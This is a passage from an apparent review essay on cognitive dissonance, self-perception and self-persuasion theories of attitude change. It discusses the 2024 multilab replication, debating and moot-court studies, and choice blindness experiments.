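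Russell Fazio joined Zanna and Cooper to propose a compromise in *Dissonance and self-perception* (1977). Most people hold one position on an issue but would also accept some others near it. Psychologists call this range the latitude of acceptance, and the positions a person finds objectionable the latitude of rejection. The three researchers suggested that self-perception explains attitude change when people endorse a position they find acceptable, and dissonance explains it when they endorse one they find objectionable.

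Their experiment used the same logic as the pill study. Among students who could attribute any tension to an outside cause, those who had freely endorsed a position they rejected changed their attitudes no more than students who had no choice. Those who had freely endorsed a position they found acceptable still changed, which suggests that tension had little to do with their change.

For example, someone who favours a small tax rise might sign a group statement calling for a somewhat larger one, which she finds mildly unwelcome but can live with. This division implies that signing should cause her little or no discomfort, but that she may later take her signature as a sign that she supports the larger rise. No unpleasant feeling would alert her that her view was shifting.

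If the statement calls for doubling the tax, which she strongly opposes, signing it freely should make her uncomfortable, and she might come to see some merit in doubling it. Her attitude should stay the same, though, if she has a good excuse for signing or blames her discomfort on a long, bad-tempered meeting. She is also much more likely to refuse to sign. In a real ratification vote, therefore, many of the people whom dissonance could affect never sign, while people with milder objections do, and their attitudes may gradually shift.

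The evidence for this neat division is thin. The 1977 experiment had 48 participants in six groups of eight, and one person's unusual reaction can greatly change the average of a group that small.

Choice blindness experiments are hard to place in this division. A switched answer often expresses a view the participant would normally reject, but participants who take it for their own may feel no conflict. *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm* offers some indirect evidence. A week before switching the answers, the researchers measured participants' preference for consistency, meaning how much they like their beliefs and behaviour to match. If people accept or correct false answers to avoid feeling inconsistent, this preference should predict which they do. It did not predict this, and neither did participants' commitment to the attitude.

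The researchers take this as evidence against dissonance as an explanation of choice blindness. The evidence is fairly weak, because someone who values consistency might either correct the answer to match their real view or defend it to avoid seeming to contradict themselves. If some people did each, the two tendencies would cancel out. The result also concerns who accepts a false answer, not why attitudes change afterwards.

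### The multilab replication

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran the largest dissonance experiment up to that time, with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Reviewers approved the design and main analyses before data collection began. The team based the experiment on a 1983 study by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, in which students wrote in favour of banning alcohol on campus. Croyle and Cooper had only ten people in each group and found an effect size (d) of 2.40, more than five times the typical effect in social psychology.

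At most laboratories, the new experiment was about raising the university's tuition fees. Students at 37 of the laboratories first gave their attitude in a survey at least a week beforehand, on a scale from 1 to 9 where higher numbers meant more support. When they came to the laboratory, they read that a university committee was considering the policy and would use the arguments they wrote. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

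- In the high-choice condition, students wrote arguments for the policy after the experimenter reminded them that this was voluntary and asked whether they were willing. They also signed a form to say that they understood the task and would receive any payment or course credit even if they declined.
- In the low-choice condition, the experimenter simply told students to write arguments for the policy.
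- In the neutral condition, students had the same free choice as in the high-choice condition but wrote about other policies that a future committee should examine.

Everyone had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs, then immediately rated their attitude. The researchers excluded people who had guessed the purpose of the study or would not be at the university the following year, and dropped one laboratory where too many students refused to take part. This left 3,822 people, of whom 2,724 had rated their attitude both before and after writing. The table shows the averages, with attitude change calculated only for those 2,724 people.

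| Measure | High choice | Low choice | Neutral essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Attitude beforehand (1 to 9) | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Attitude afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Attitude change | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable (1 to 5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

Students in the high-choice condition felt considerably freer to decline than those in the low-choice condition, but their attitudes changed by almost exactly the same amount. The difference in attitude change was d = 0.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.11. Even at the top of that range, free choice would have added only about a fifth of a point.

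Students who freely argued for the policy moved about half a point further towards it than students who freely wrote about something else (d = 0.31). The average attitude among those who argued for it was still only 2.60 out of 9 afterwards, so the typical student remained firmly opposed. The neutral group moved too, perhaps because they had also read that the university was seriously considering the policy. Without that group as a comparison, the essay's effect would have looked twice as large.

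Vaidis and colleagues got the same pattern when they averaged four attitude questions instead of using one, and they found no significant variation between laboratories. Dissonance researchers have usually dropped anyone who refuses to write the essay or slips in arguments for their own side, which can remove about a fifth of a group. Vaidis and colleagues kept these participants in their main analysis, following the intention-to-treat rule. When they excluded these participants, the gap between high and low choice grew from 0.03 points to 0.09, a gap that could still easily be due to chance.

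### Was discomfort responsible?

Students who argued for the policy reported more discomfort and conflict than students who wrote the neutral essay, whether or not they had a choice. This fits Festinger's original idea that inconsistency is unpleasant. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers said the essay's effect "tends to support the core hypothesis" of dissonance theory.

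But the discomfort did not explain the attitude change. If students had changed their attitudes because they felt uncomfortable, adjusting for their discomfort should have shrunk the difference between the high-choice and neutral groups. Instead, the difference grew from 0.46 points to 0.51, and to 0.63 when the researchers adjusted for feelings of conflict. Within the high-choice group, the students who felt worst ended up least favourable to the policy.

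The most natural explanation is that students who hated the idea of higher fees found the essay unpleasant to write and also remained opposed. A defender of dissonance theory could reply that the researchers asked about feelings only after students had rated their attitudes, so students who had already resolved the conflict might have remembered the essay as less uncomfortable than it was. Vaidis and colleagues are cautious for this reason, and because they did not design the experiment to study feelings. Their results show that arguing against one's own view is uncomfortable, but not whether that discomfort changes anyone's mind.

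The researchers argue that the discomfort counts against a self-perception explanation, since Bem's theory has no role for it. This conclusion seems premature, because students could have felt uncomfortable but changed their attitudes for an unrelated reason. A bigger problem for Bem's theory is that choice had no effect. Students who were told to write the essay should have discounted it as evidence of their own views, but their attitudes changed as much as those of students who could refuse.

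The result also fits poorly with the compromise that Fazio, Zanna and Cooper proposed. The average starting attitude was 1.6 out of 9, which means that most students strongly opposed the policy. They should therefore have felt dissonance, and free choice should have mattered. A simpler possibility is that students persuaded themselves with the arguments they wrote, which would happen with or without a choice.

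The students rated their attitudes immediately after writing, so the experiment provides no evidence that even the half-point difference lasted until the next day. It also didn't test the effect of endorsing a position without arguing for it. Students in the high-choice condition signed an agreement to write arguments, not a statement that they supported the policy.

### Did the low-choice group feel free?

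Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones, psychologists who study dissonance, responded that the comparison had failed because the low-choice group had too much choice. Its average rating of 4.44 was close to the middle of the nine-point scale. If these students felt fairly free to decline, they too would have experienced dissonance, which would explain why they changed as much as the others.

In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied for the replication team. They gathered 61 earlier studies that reported how free people had felt, and agreed that their own low-choice group had felt freer than most such groups. But in nine of the studies the low-choice group had felt even freer, and the researchers in all nine had interpreted their results as supporting dissonance theory.

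The objection also depends on how perceived freedom affects attitude change. If people change more the freer they feel, the two-point gap in perceived freedom should have produced some difference between the groups. A difference should also have appeared if there is a threshold, so that anyone who feels moderately free experiences the full effect. The low-choice students' ratings of their freedom varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.78, so many of them must have felt that they had little freedom, compared with far fewer in the high-choice group. If those students had changed less because they felt unfree, the low-choice group's average change should have been noticeably lower.

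In *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) compared students by how free they said they had felt, rather than by whether they had been in the high- or low-choice condition. Those who argued for the policy moved towards it only if they reported feeling very free. The researchers see this as support for the original theory, and suggest that the traditional way of varying choice no longer works well. Sleegers and colleagues accept that this is possible, because modern consent forms stress that participants can refuse, so even people given a plain instruction may feel free.

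Nobody randomly assigned students to feel free, so the feeling may not have caused the attitude change. Suppose half the students in each group strongly oppose higher fees, feel trapped by the task and don't change their minds. The other half care less, feel free and move two points. Students who felt free would then show all the attitude change, even though the feeling had no effect on it. Each group would also move by an average of one point, which is roughly what happened. Sleegers and colleagues raise this possibility, and add that some people may feel more in control of their lives and be more relaxed about changing their opinions.

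They also point out that students in the neutral group who felt freer changed their attitudes less, which dissonance theory doesn't explain. As with discomfort, the researchers asked about freedom only after students had reported their attitudes, so a student who had come to like the policy more might have looked back on the task as more voluntary.

The reanalysis is therefore compatible with dissonance theory but supports it only weakly. In the more trustworthy comparison, between randomly assigned groups, making students feel considerably freer had almost no effect on their attitudes.

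The Harmon-Joneses also objected to details of the procedure. They suggested that students may have blamed their discomfort on the pandemic or on a nervous experimenter, and that a filler task before the essay may have made the issue seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues replied that blaming the pandemic should have removed the effect of writing the essay too. They added that if a short filler task could prevent dissonance, it would rarely occur in ordinary life, because people are almost always in the middle of something.

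### How strong was the earlier evidence?

The failed replication matters more because the earlier experiments on choice were small. Sleegers and colleagues identified 104 earlier studies that had varied choice and used a counterattitudinal essay. These studies had an average of about 17 people per group, and the largest had 70. A researcher needs about 86 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology. None of the earlier studies had registered its plans in advance.

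Small studies can mislead even when everyone involved is honest. With ten people in a group, only a very large difference is statistically significant, so if journals mainly publish significant results, the published studies will exaggerate the effect. In their two 1967 experiments, Linder, Cooper and Jones had 55 and 50 participants, divided among five groups in each experiment. The pill study had about ten people per group. The findings may still be correct, but they are weak support for the detailed claims that psychologists built on them.

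Sleegers and colleagues conclude that the effect of choice is unreliable, and that anyone who thinks it appears only under special conditions should specify those conditions in advance. They do not claim to have disproved dissonance theory. They tested one procedure, and researchers have studied dissonance in other ways, such as by reminding people that they fail to practise what they preach.

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

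The argument reached a wider audience in 2025, when Shayla Love asked in The New Yorker whether cognitive dissonance was real. The Harmon-Joneses replied in March 2026 with *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism*. They note that a second reanalysis of the replication data, by David Lishner, also found more attitude change among people who felt freer. This reanalysis adds little support, because it uses data from the same students and also can't show that feeling freer caused the change.

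They also ask why anyone would replicate an article in which only one of two experiments had found the predicted attitude change. This is a reasonable criticism, but the mixed result also suggests that the effect was already hard to produce. Vaidis and colleagues had picked that experiment because it measured attitudes both before and after the essay and had two comparison groups, which many others lacked.

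The Harmon-Joneses also cite experiments in which GPT-4o, an AI model, changed its stated attitudes after writing an essay, and changed them more when it had a choice about what to write. They suggest this may be the best proof that people do the same, because the model learned the tendency from humans. However, the model's training text probably included many descriptions of dissonance experiments and their expected results, and it could have learned the pattern from these even if people don't behave that way.

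*Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a 2025 preprint critical of the theory, reviews evidence from outside the laboratory on military conscription, fraternity hazing and groups whose prophecies failed. Conscripts did not come to justify their service in the way the author expected from dissonance theory, harsher hazing was not associated with greater solidarity, and most cults did not survive a failed prophecy.

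The conscription evidence weakens dissonance theory less than it seems to, because conscripts have a good excuse for serving and the standard version of the theory therefore predicts little attitude change. Hazing is a better test, because students usually choose to join a fraternity and could leave. But group solidarity depends on many things besides how members justify what they went through.

Culture might also matter. The registered plan for *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* proposes using the replication data to test whether the effects are stronger in individualistic countries, where people may have more need to see their actions as expressing who they are. Such a difference could exist even with an overall average effect of zero, although a large one is unlikely because results were similar across laboratories.

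The most direct test would be another large experiment in which the low-choice group clearly felt unable to refuse. That would be hard to arrange today because ethics rules require researchers to tell participants that they can leave at any time.

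## The self-persuasion view: making the arguments does the work

In the multilab replication, students who wrote in favour of higher tuition fees moved towards the policy by about the same amount whether or not they had a choice. A simple explanation is self-persuasion, which is attitude change produced by arguments a person has generated. Someone who has to argue for a position looks for reasons that support it and pays less attention to reasons against it. They also tend to pick reasons they find convincing. Afterwards they can think of more points in its favour than before, and their attitude moves towards it.

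On this view, people can persuade themselves of a position that someone else chose for them. They don't need to believe the position is their own, as self-perception theory would require, or feel discomfort about defending it, as dissonance theory would.

### Speakers and listeners

Irving Janis and Bert King ran the classic experiment in 1954. Students came to the laboratory in groups of three, and each gave an informal talk on one topic while the other two listened. The topics were how many cinemas would still be open in three years, how much meat would be available in the near future, and how soon there would be a cure for the common cold. Each speaker received an outline of the case for a much lower figure than most students had estimated some weeks earlier, and had to present it as if they believed it.

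Speakers moved further towards the talk's conclusion than listeners did on cinemas and meat, but not on the common cold. Janis and King noticed that students who spoke about the cold had mostly stuck to the outline, while speakers on the other topics had added more points of their own. This suggested that improvising mattered more than speaking, but the researchers had only three topics to compare and thought of the explanation after seeing the results.

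In 1956 they tested the idea directly, using a talk about compulsory military service. Some students read a script aloud, while others read it silently and then gave the talk in their own words. The improvisers changed their opinions more, even though they were less satisfied with their performance. Speakers therefore seem unlikely to come to favor a position just because they are pleased with how they presented it.

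Greenwald (1969), in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, acknowledged that the experimental evidence was mixed on whether arguing changes people more than listening does, although he thought the most recent studies favoured arguing. He also thought that psychologists had a poor understanding of why arguing worked.

### Why a person's own arguments might persuade them

One proposed reason is that having a side to defend affects how people take in information. Linda Babcock and colleagues tested this in 1995 by having pairs of people negotiate a settlement in a mock legal dispute. Some participants learned their side before they read the case materials, and others learned it afterwards. By the time they gave their opinions, everyone had the same reason to want their own side to win. But pairs who knew their sides while reading disagreed more about what a fair settlement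 would be, with an effect of about one standard deviation. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele report in *Self-Persuasion* (2021) that a later replication found an effect about half as large.

Greenwald studied how people judge arguments when they expect to argue for a side. He told 50 students that they would write an essay in favour of either a general college education or a specialised, career-focused one. Before they could start, he asked them to judge whether each of ten statements was valid. Five supported general education and five supported specialised education. He scored the judgements from −10 to +10 according to which side they favoured, and compared students who had initially preferred general education with those who had preferred specialised.

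| Students | Gap between the two camps' scores |
|---|---|
| Expected to defend their own view | 7.95 |
| Expected to write nothing (a further 48 students) | 5.44 |
| Expected to argue against their own view | 1.70 |

People normally judge arguments for their own side more favorably. Students who expected to argue for the other side accepted similar numbers of arguments from both sides. Greenwald concluded that arguing against one's own view can be persuasive because it makes people consider the opposing case fairly, which they seldom do otherwise.

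Their opinions shifted too, although the experiment ended before anyone had written an essay. On a scale from 0 (general) to 20 (specialised), students who preferred general education averaged 7.6 with no essay to write and 10.2 if they expected to write for specialised education. Students who preferred specialised education hardly moved when they expected to write against it. But the groups had only 10 to 15 people each, and Greenwald tested the no-essay students later instead of assigning them at random, so the uneven result may not mean much. The shift could have come from accepting the assignment, from rehearsing the essay mentally, or from reading the ten statements with a more open mind.

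People may also remember and trust their own arguments more than other people's. In a 1968 experiment by Greenwald and Rosita Albert, students remembered arguments they had improvised better than arguments another student had written. People tend to resist when they notice someone trying to persuade them, and they have less reason to be on guard against their own thoughts. The explanation based on trust is plausible, but hard to test separately from the possibility that people choose arguments that suit them.

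### A few easy reasons or many difficult ones

In 1996, Michaela Wänke and colleagues found that people who came up with three arguments for a position moved further towards it than people who came up with seven. This is surprising if people persuade themselves by thinking of arguments, because more arguments should presumably persuade them more. The proposed explanation is that people notice how easy the task feels. When reasons come quickly, there seem to be plenty of them, whereas someone who struggles to find a seventh may conclude that the case is weak.

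Müller, van Someren and colleagues (2017), in *Helping made easy*, looked for a similar effect on behaviour. They approached people sitting alone in a university cafeteria and asked them to write two or ten arguments for helping others. A young woman at the same table, who secretly worked for the researchers, then asked for feedback on an eight-page essay. In the second of two studies, some people instead read two or ten of the best arguments from the first study. A control group received only the request for help.

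| Task before the request | Agreed in study 1 | Agreed in study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote two arguments | 86% | 90% |
| Wrote ten arguments | 44% | 33% |
| Read two arguments | – | 30% |
| Read ten arguments | – | 60% |
| No arguments | 45% | 37% |

Writing two arguments persuaded people much more than reading two, even though independent judges had rated the arguments in the reading condition highly. This is good evidence that producing an argument can make it more persuasive than its content alone would. The results also suggest that ten arguments are more persuasive than two when somebody else supplies them, but less persuasive when people have to come up with their own.

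The evidence that ease explains this is weaker. People found two arguments easier to write than ten, but their ratings of ease did not account for the effect on helping. Writing ten arguments took about six minutes on average, compared with about two minutes for two, so some people may have refused to help because they had run out of time or patience. Each group had only about 20 people in the first study and 30 in the second. Hardly anyone opposes helping, so these studies provide little evidence on whether arguments that come easily can win people over to a view they reject.

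### Debaters who don't choose their side

Outside the laboratory, people usually argue for positions they already hold, which makes it hard to tell whether arguing has changed their views. Debating competitions avoid this problem by assigning sides at random. Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions between 2019 and 2021, two in person and two online. The debaters argued about 19 motions, including whether to break up technology companies and whether to fund geoengineering. They had 15 minutes to prepare and could not look anything up.

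The researchers surveyed debaters just before they began speaking and again after the hour-long debate. They used three measures:

- Debaters estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true. For a motion regretting freedom of movement in the European Union, one statement was that more than 35 percent of British respondents in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area.
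- They estimated the probability that their side of the motion would win most of the debates in the other rooms. This measured their confidence in the case and not in their own speaking.
- They divided money between a neutral charity and one that supported a side of the motion.

Debaters could win money for accurate answers to the first two questions. The two groups held the same factual beliefs before they were assigned sides. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters arguing for a motion rated facts that helped their side as 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. On the question about other rooms, the gap was 5.9 points. Donations did not clearly differ at this stage, although a small difference appeared after the debate.

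These effects are about a quarter of a standard deviation for facts and confidence. They are differences between opposing sides, so the average debater probably moved only about half that far from a neutral person's position. Averaged across all three measures, the effect was 21 percent as large as in comparable laboratory studies. The figures from competitions are probably a better guide to ordinary arguments, because laboratory researchers may choose topics that produce big effects and journals may prefer to publish such results.

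The two sides remained divided after the debates. Debaters could list more of their opponents' arguments by the end, but the gap in factual beliefs narrowed only slightly, from about 7 points to 5, and that change could be due to chance. The gap in confidence grew slightly. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. More experienced debaters shifted their factual beliefs about half as much but gained just as much confidence in their side.

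The competitions also provide a direct test of biased search. During preparation, debaters came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. The researchers estimated that this imbalance explained 14 percent of the shift in factual beliefs and 44 percent of the shift in confidence. These estimates are uncertain because debaters reported the number of arguments themselves, and nobody randomly varied how many they thought of. Still, the low figure for factual beliefs suggests that something besides the number of arguments contributed to that shift. The strength of the arguments may have mattered, or debaters may have come to believe in their side partly because they wanted it to win.

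### Law students and lawyers

Lawyers also argue for sides they may not believe in, and their clients depend on them for a realistic view of the case. Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, studied students who argued fictional appeals in moot court competitions at four American law schools over two years. The students, randomly assigned to represent the petitioner (who brings the appeal) or the respondent, tended to think that the merits favoured their own side.

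By then, students had typically spent more than 30 hours on the case, so the bias might have built up gradually. Spamann (2024) found that it appeared within 40 minutes. More than half of the law students who represented the petitioner predicted the petitioner would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those on the other side. A reminder meant to counter the bias did not help. This result is discouraging for proposals such as the suggestion in UC Davis School of Law's *Attorneys Beware* that law schools teach students more about overconfidence.

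Some psychologists have suggested that people deceive themselves because sincere speakers are more persuasive, but two studies leave it unclear whether believing in one's side is useful. Eigen and Listokin found that overconfident students performed worse. At the debating competitions, speakers whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side scored slightly better, though this result was weak.

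### Taking a side without making an argument

Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020), in *The Automatic Influence of Advocacy on Lawyers and Novices*, present evidence that challenges the idea that making arguments is what changes people's attitudes. In their first experiment, participants read about Harrison, a finance executive on trial for fraud. The story explicitly stated either that he was guilty or that hackers had made him look guilty. Participants then played either his defence attorney or the prosecutor in a computer game.

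Players in the game pressed a key and made no arguments. Each time Harrison's photograph appeared with "GUILTY" under it, a defence attorney had two seconds to remove the word by pressing the space bar. Prosecutors did the same with "INNOCENT". The five best players in each role would win ten dollars.

Across ten experiments with 3,104 people, Melnikoff and Strohminger found that an incentive to advocate for a side changed people's beliefs about character, guilt and punishment. The bias appeared among professional lawyers and among people who could earn money by forming accurate beliefs. In one experiment, the researchers even warned participants that their role could bias them and told them to avoid this. Melnikoff and Strohminger concluded that the effect is automatic and that people cannot control it.

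A supporter of the self-persuasion view could reply that participants may have thought of reasons silently, since someone who has to defend Harrison might dwell on his good qualities. Greenwald's experiment doesn't rule this out either. But if silent thoughts in a key-pressing game count as self-persuasion, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. A more natural reading is that having a reason to want one side to win can shift beliefs, and that producing arguments then adds to the shift. The improvised talks and the cafeteria studies are better evidence that producing arguments has this added effect than the debating and legal studies are, because they compared people who produced arguments with people who only received them.

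### Explaining answers that people know are not theirs

In most choice blindness experiments, participants believe that the switched answer is their own and also give reasons for it. Either could change their attitude. Artenie, Olson and colleagues separated the two in a 2023 study of experiential avoidance. They randomly assigned 145 students to three groups. The control group explained three of their own answers, the choice blindness group explained secretly altered answers, and the no-deception group explained answers altered in the same way but knew that these were hypothetical.

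If false beliefs about oneself cause the change, attitudes should shift only in the choice blindness group, because students in the no-deception group had no reason to treat a hypothetical answer as evidence of what they thought. If giving reasons causes it, attitudes in both groups should shift about equally.

Both groups shifted, and a week later the researchers found no large difference between them. Deception therefore seems unnecessary for at least some of the change.

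Finding no large difference is not the same as finding that the groups changed equally. If the researchers divided the students evenly, each group had about 48 people. For a simple comparison of two such groups, the 95 percent margin of error in standard deviations is:

1.96 × √(1/48 + 1/48) ≈ 0.40

So even if the two groups had ended with identical averages, the true difference between them could have been as large as d = 0.4 in either direction, which is larger than the essay-writing effect of 0.31 in the multilab replication. Adjusting for students' earlier answers would reduce this margin, but probably not enough to rule out a modest difference. An 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 would have required about 390 people in each group. It is therefore unclear whether a false belief about one's own answer adds quite a lot to the effect of explaining it or adds nothing.

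The study found no spread to other outcomes, but it could likewise easily have missed a small improvement in depression or life satisfaction. *Open-label choice blindness*, another report on the study, adds that students' overall avoidance scores did not change, but a shift in only three items would have had a limited effect on those scores.

The two groups could also have changed for different reasons. Olson and colleagues suggest that explaining an answer can change attitudes whether or not people believe the answer is theirs, and that believing it is theirs can change attitudes separately. The second process would help explain why people in the acknowledge condition of the 2018 study by Strandberg and colleagues shifted without giving reasons.

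The study would have provided better evidence for self-persuasion if a fourth group had read the hypothetical answers without explaining them. Students in the no-deception group might have shifted because they remembered the altered answers or guessed what the researchers hoped to find. They may also have welcomed a reason to avoid fewer things, since avoidance can get in the way of what people want. People may change their attitudes less when they have to explain a hypothetical political opinion that they dislike.

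### When arguing fails to persuade

People with strong, well-informed views should be harder to persuade. Wood (1982), in *The retrieval of attitude relevant information from memory*, argues that people whose attitudes draw on their own beliefs and experiences can easily think of counterarguments. Greenwald similarly suspected that taking the other side makes people fairer only towards information that is new to them. Someone who has spent years rejecting the case for a tax already knows their objections to it, so writing out that case may not change their mind. In the multilab replication, students who had argued for higher fees still firmly opposed them on average.

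Organisers of debating competitions choose motions with reasonable arguments on both sides, which may exaggerate the effect. Even then, the results varied widely between motions. Factual beliefs shifted more than three times as much as the average when the motion was about using private military companies against terrorism. But debaters' factual beliefs leaned slightly against their assigned side when they argued about whether, during a housing shortage, governments should seize homes their owners don't live in. That may be chance, since the estimates for single motions are imprecise, but it shows that arguing for a position doesn't reliably make people believe it.

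People can also refuse to argue for a position, or argue so half-heartedly that they don't persuade themselves. Debaters occasionally sit out a motion that makes them very uncomfortable, and some participants in dissonance experiments slip in points for their own side. People who struggle to think of good reasons may end up more opposed if they take the difficulty as a sign that the position is weak. An organiser who asks everyone to write reasons for a draft could therefore persuade people who are mildly in favour while making its opponents more certain.

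Schwardmann and colleagues caution that their results may not apply when people argue to reach agreement rather than to win. Members of a deliberating group may look for reasons on several sides, and nobody rewards them for defeating the other members.

### Signing without giving reasons

The self-persuasion view predicts that signing a statement will do little to change the signer's attitude if they don't think about the reasons for it. Greenwald traced this idea in 1968 to two works published in 1953. In one, Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley argued that people can memorise a new opinion without accepting it. In the other, Herbert Kelman proposed that going along with an opinion changes people's attitudes more if it leads them to think of supporting arguments, and less if it prompts objections.

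Suppose two people sign a statement calling for a higher local tax. One signs because the meeting has overrun and she wants to go home. The other signs after thinking about how the money could repair his daughter's school. On the self-persuasion view, only he should become more favourable to the tax. But he might have had the same thought while reading the draft, in which case the change would be part of the reading effect and signing would have added nothing.

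If the self-persuasion view is right, signing a text should have almost no effect on people's attitudes unless the request to sign makes them think of new reasons. People who write down a few reasons of their own after reading the text should change their attitudes more than people who only read it, whether or not they also sign.

Small changes in procedure could therefore affect attitudes more than signing the statement does. Asking people "Why do you support this statement?" encourages them to persuade themselves much more than asking for the best argument on each side. Expecting to defend the statement could also have an effect. Greenwald's results suggest that if organisers tell participants beforehand that they will present the final text to journalists or politicians, those who disagree with it will read the arguments in its favour more sympathetically, before they have decided whether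 to approve it.

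## The sceptical view: is the change real, and does it last?

Self-perception theory, dissonance theory and self-persuasion all try to explain attitude change, which assumes that attitudes really do change. Sceptics think researchers have often mistaken something else for attitude change. Participants who seem to accept a position may know that it isn't theirs, and ratings can move for reasons that have little to do with attitudes. Even a real change may disappear within a month.

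### Noticing a switch and keeping quiet

Choice blindness researchers usually treat a switch as unnoticed if the participant doesn't object to it. Pablo Grassi and colleagues at the University of Tübingen tested that assumption in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, published in December 2025. In their first experiment, 41 people guessed which photograph in each of 30 colour pairs had scored higher for beauty in a competition. After 16 of these choices, participants saw a picture for five seconds and explained why they had chosen it, though in eight of those cases it was the picture they had turned down.

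Participants objected to 56 percent of the switches, either directly or by describing the picture they had really chosen. The researchers then revealed the trick and gave participants a sheet showing all 30 pairs to mark where the wrong picture had appeared. Participants correctly marked 83 percent of the switches they had not objected to. They wrongly marked only about 3 percent of the pairs without a switch, so they were not marking pairs at random.

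Ten people never objected during the experiment but afterwards marked an average of 6.7 of the eight switches. Another 23 objected to only some of the switches. Up to 33 of the 41 participants may therefore have noticed switches they did not report at the time.

Some of them could have worked out the switch only in hindsight, when they remembered explaining one picture but saw on the sheet that they much preferred the other. However, 30 of the 41 had already mentioned the wrong pictures when the experimenter asked whether anything about the experiment had struck them, before they heard about the trick.

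The researchers also measured pupil size, since pupils widen when people are surprised. Pupils widened more for switched pictures than for unswitched ones, even when the participant did not object. This is weaker evidence than the memory test, because pupils also widen with mental effort. Another team that found a similar reaction in 2023 thought that participants were working harder without being aware of the switch.

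People had ordinary reasons for keeping quiet about the switches. Most of those who objected to only some of the switches said they had thought that they had pressed the wrong key or that the computer had made a mistake. Nine of the ten who never objected had assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. One of them reacted to the first two switches with remarks such as "Huh? I did not choose that" and then gave reasons for choosing the picture anyway.

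A second experiment, with 23 people, used black-and-white photographs of faces, as the original choice blindness study had. Participants later identified only 29 percent of the switches they had let pass, which looks much more like genuine blindness. But they also identified only 53 percent of the switches they had objected to aloud, which they had certainly noticed. Unfamiliar faces are hard to remember, so the test misses many switches that people noticed at the time.

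A rough correction is possible. Participants wrongly marked about 9 percent of the unswitched pairs of faces. Suppose they marked 53 percent of the switches they had noticed and 9 percent of those they had not. The share of unreported switches that they had noticed would then be:

(29 − 9) / (53 − 9) ≈ 0.45

This assumes that people remember a switch equally well whether or not they complained about it, but complaining probably makes it more memorable. So even with faces, participants may have noticed about half of the switches they did not complain about.

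### What silent noticing means for attitude change

Self-perception theory does not apply to people who know that an answer isn't theirs, because they can't treat it as evidence of what they think. Their attitudes might still change, as students' attitudes did in the study by Olson and colleagues, even when they knew they were explaining made-up answers. If some participants know about the switch but don't say so, the average change is much harder to interpret.

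Suppose that accepted answers move 20 points on average, and that half the people who accepted them had noticed the switch. If those who noticed did not move at all, the others moved 40 points, and believing the false answer had a large effect. If both halves moved 20 points, believing it made no difference. The first result would strongly support Bem's theory and the second would be a serious problem for it, but the average would be the same in both cases.

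Knowingly going along with a false answer could even strengthen the original view. In three experiments, Johar and Sengupta found that people who lied about a weakly held attitude later brought their true attitude to mind more easily. That attitude also lasted better and matched their behaviour more closely. One explanation is that people have to think of their real opinion to misreport it. If some participants in choice blindness experiments are lying, they lower the average attitude change, and the others change more than that average. But many people who notice the switch and say nothing aren't lying. They may think they pressed the wrong key and be unsure.

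The Tübingen results may not carry over to political opinions. Participants judged pictures that meant nothing to them, and the researchers did not ask later whether participants had come to like the switched pictures more. Participants also had more chances to become suspicious, with eight switches compared with two in the study by Strandberg and colleagues, although 31 of the 41 participants in the first experiment later identified the first switch.

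Silence is also stronger evidence of acceptance when objecting is easy, as in the 2018 political experiments, where people could correct an answer by pressing a button. In a face-to-face interview with a paper form, objecting can feel like accusing the experimenter of something. Grassi and colleagues expect silent noticing in these studies too, for different reasons, but they did not test one.

### Liking a choice after learning that it was random

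People can also come to like something because they think they chose it, and go on liking it after they learn that they didn't. Nakamura and Kawabata (2013), in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, told 20 people in Tokyo that two faces would flash on a screen too briefly to see, and asked them to pick the one they preferred by intuition. The flash actually contained two copies of an irrelevant face. Two other faces, which the participant had earlier rated equally, then appeared, and a coloured frame marked one of them as the participant's choice. When participants rated all the faces again, their ratings of the "chosen" faces rose and their ratings of the others stayed about the same.

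Whether ratings changed depended on the question people thought they were answering. Ratings did not change when another 20 people tried to pick the face they liked less, or when participants in a third experiment tried to pick the rounder face. So seeing a frame around a face isn't enough to make people like it. In the fourth experiment, the researchers told participants that their choices had been random, and ratings of the chosen faces still rose.

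This weakens the sceptical argument that the liking depends entirely on a false belief about the past, since correcting the belief should then have removed it. But the Tokyo participants learned the truth only after choosing, whereas the Tübingen participants who noticed but said nothing had doubts while they were explaining the picture. The Tokyo participants may have looked for attractive features in a face they thought they had chosen, and those features were still there when they learned they hadn't chosen it. The experiments were small and used computer-generated faces. They also measured liking in the same session, so they don't show whether the effect would last until the next day.

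### Remembering an answer, pleasing the experimenter, or changing one's mind

A new rating can match a false answer because the participant remembers that answer and repeats it. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) identified a related weakness in two earlier studies of faces. Participants in those studies gave ratings immediately after the choice or explanation, and always saw the supposedly chosen face first, so they could save effort by giving the first face the higher number.

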